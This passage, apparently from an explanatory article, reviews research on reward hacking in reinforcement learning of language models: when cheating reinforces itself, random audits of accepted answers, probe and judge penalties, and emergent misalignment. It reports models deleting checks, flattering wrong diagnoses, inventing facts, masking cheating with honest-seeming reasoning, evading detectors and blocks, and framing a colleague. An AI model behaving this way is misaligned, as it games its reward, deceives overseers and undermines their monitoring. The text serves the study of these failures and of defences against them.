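The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers. It can be negative, in which case learning the task works against cheating. The second term is never negative and increases with q. Cheating can therefore reinforce itself, because errors that are already common contribute more to each update, which makes them more common still.

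In the simplest case, there are only three answers, one of each type, and each has its own parameter. The condition then reduces to whether the accepted error is more common than the correct answer. The language model experiment began in the unfavorable case, with 39.1% accepted errors and 30.5% correct answers.

Neural networks don't always follow this simple rule, because different answers share parameters. On the number puzzle, the model deleted the check in only 1.6% of answers at the start, far less often than it solved a puzzle, but by the end of the penalty runs it deleted the check in about 26%. One possible reason is that these figures are averages over all puzzles, and on the hardest ones deleting the check may have been almost the only way to earn the reward.

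A growing share of errors among accepted answers (q) doesn't always mean fewer correct answers. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60%. If q rises from 20% to 30%, correct answers go from 40% of all answers to 42%. If q rises to 40% instead, they fall to 36%. Moya and colleagues chose the starting value of q in simulations of a simpler choice problem. Correctness kept improving when q started at 10%, improved and then declined when it started at 30%, and declined throughout when it started at 50%.

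### What random audits add

More data from the same checker can't solve the problem. Two tasks might be identical except that only answer A is correct in the first and only answer B is correct in the second. If the checker accepts both answers in both tasks, the two training runs produce identical records. A method that uses only those records must treat the tasks alike, so if it suppresses the wrong answer in one, it suppresses the right answer in the other. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, which doesn't apply to a detector that has other information about which answers are correct.

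The proposed remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted answers to check whether each is correct. The algorithm uses the audited errors to estimate which change to the parameters would make errors more likely, then moves the policy in the opposite direction. Before applying this correction, it removes the part that would slow the growth in acceptance.

When every accepted answer was audited, about 293 per run, correctness rose to 97.2% instead of falling to 2.2%. When a quarter were audited, about 72 per run, it rose to 95.2%. A simpler version that subtracted the whole correction reached slightly higher correctness, 98.4% and 96.1% respectively, but took longer.

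An audit rate of 25% worked because every accepted error was equally likely to be audited. The number-puzzle detector started with a higher overall recall, about 43% (2.0 out of 4.7), because it caught every always-passing test, but it caught none of the deleted checks. A detector that catches a few violations of every kind may therefore be safer as a training penalty than one that catches all violations of a single kind. The audits also relied on a program that knew the right answers, whereas people auditing real work could overlook the same errors every time.

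### Where penalties have worked

Detectors with broader coverage have produced better results. Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. Half of the suggestions were wrong, but the model earned partial credit for agreeing with them. A probe used as a simple penalty didn't reduce this sycophancy. The researchers then lowered the probe's cut-off, used easier questions and switched to screening. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. A more capable judge, with similar changes, reduced it by 23.2 points.

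On a second task, the model wrote short biographies and earned more reward for including more facts, so it invented some. The improved judge reduced the fabrication by 86.2 points, suppressing it completely, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had detected 68% of the violations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The judge may have succeeded, unlike the number-puzzle detector, because its instructions described reward hacking in general terms and did not exempt any particular kind.

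Training can produce violations that even a general judge misses. On the programming task, policies penalised by the judge Qwen3 235B added an explanation after the code in 29% of cheating answers, compared with 5% for policies trained without a judge. In three of these runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Adding a second judge may therefore leave much of the loss in accuracy uncorrected, although stronger judges or better prompts might correct more of it.

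The outcome also depends on the rest of the training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training against a deception detector can produce either an honest model or one that conceals its deception, and that sufficiently strong KL and detector penalties can favour honesty.

There is less evidence from industry. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites the Qwen developers' finding that penalising specific patterns of cheating reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. When the developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

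### Consequences beyond the task

A model that learns to cheat undetected on one task may also misbehave on others. In 2025, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in its production coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. Most of their models learned to cheat, but misbehaviour on unrelated tests varied. One model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts on one test and misbehaved in 10% or fewer on the others listed. In one setting, the largest model misbehaved less after training than before.

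Some of these models also became harder to monitor even when trained without a detector. With a KL penalty, they learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A detector that relied on this reasoning could miss such answers from the start.

Golechha and colleagues compared their models with ones trained in the same way but with the loopholes closed, so that cheating earned nothing. A penalty with a blind spot still leaves some cheating rewarded, and they did not test whether that would be enough to cause the wider misbehaviour.
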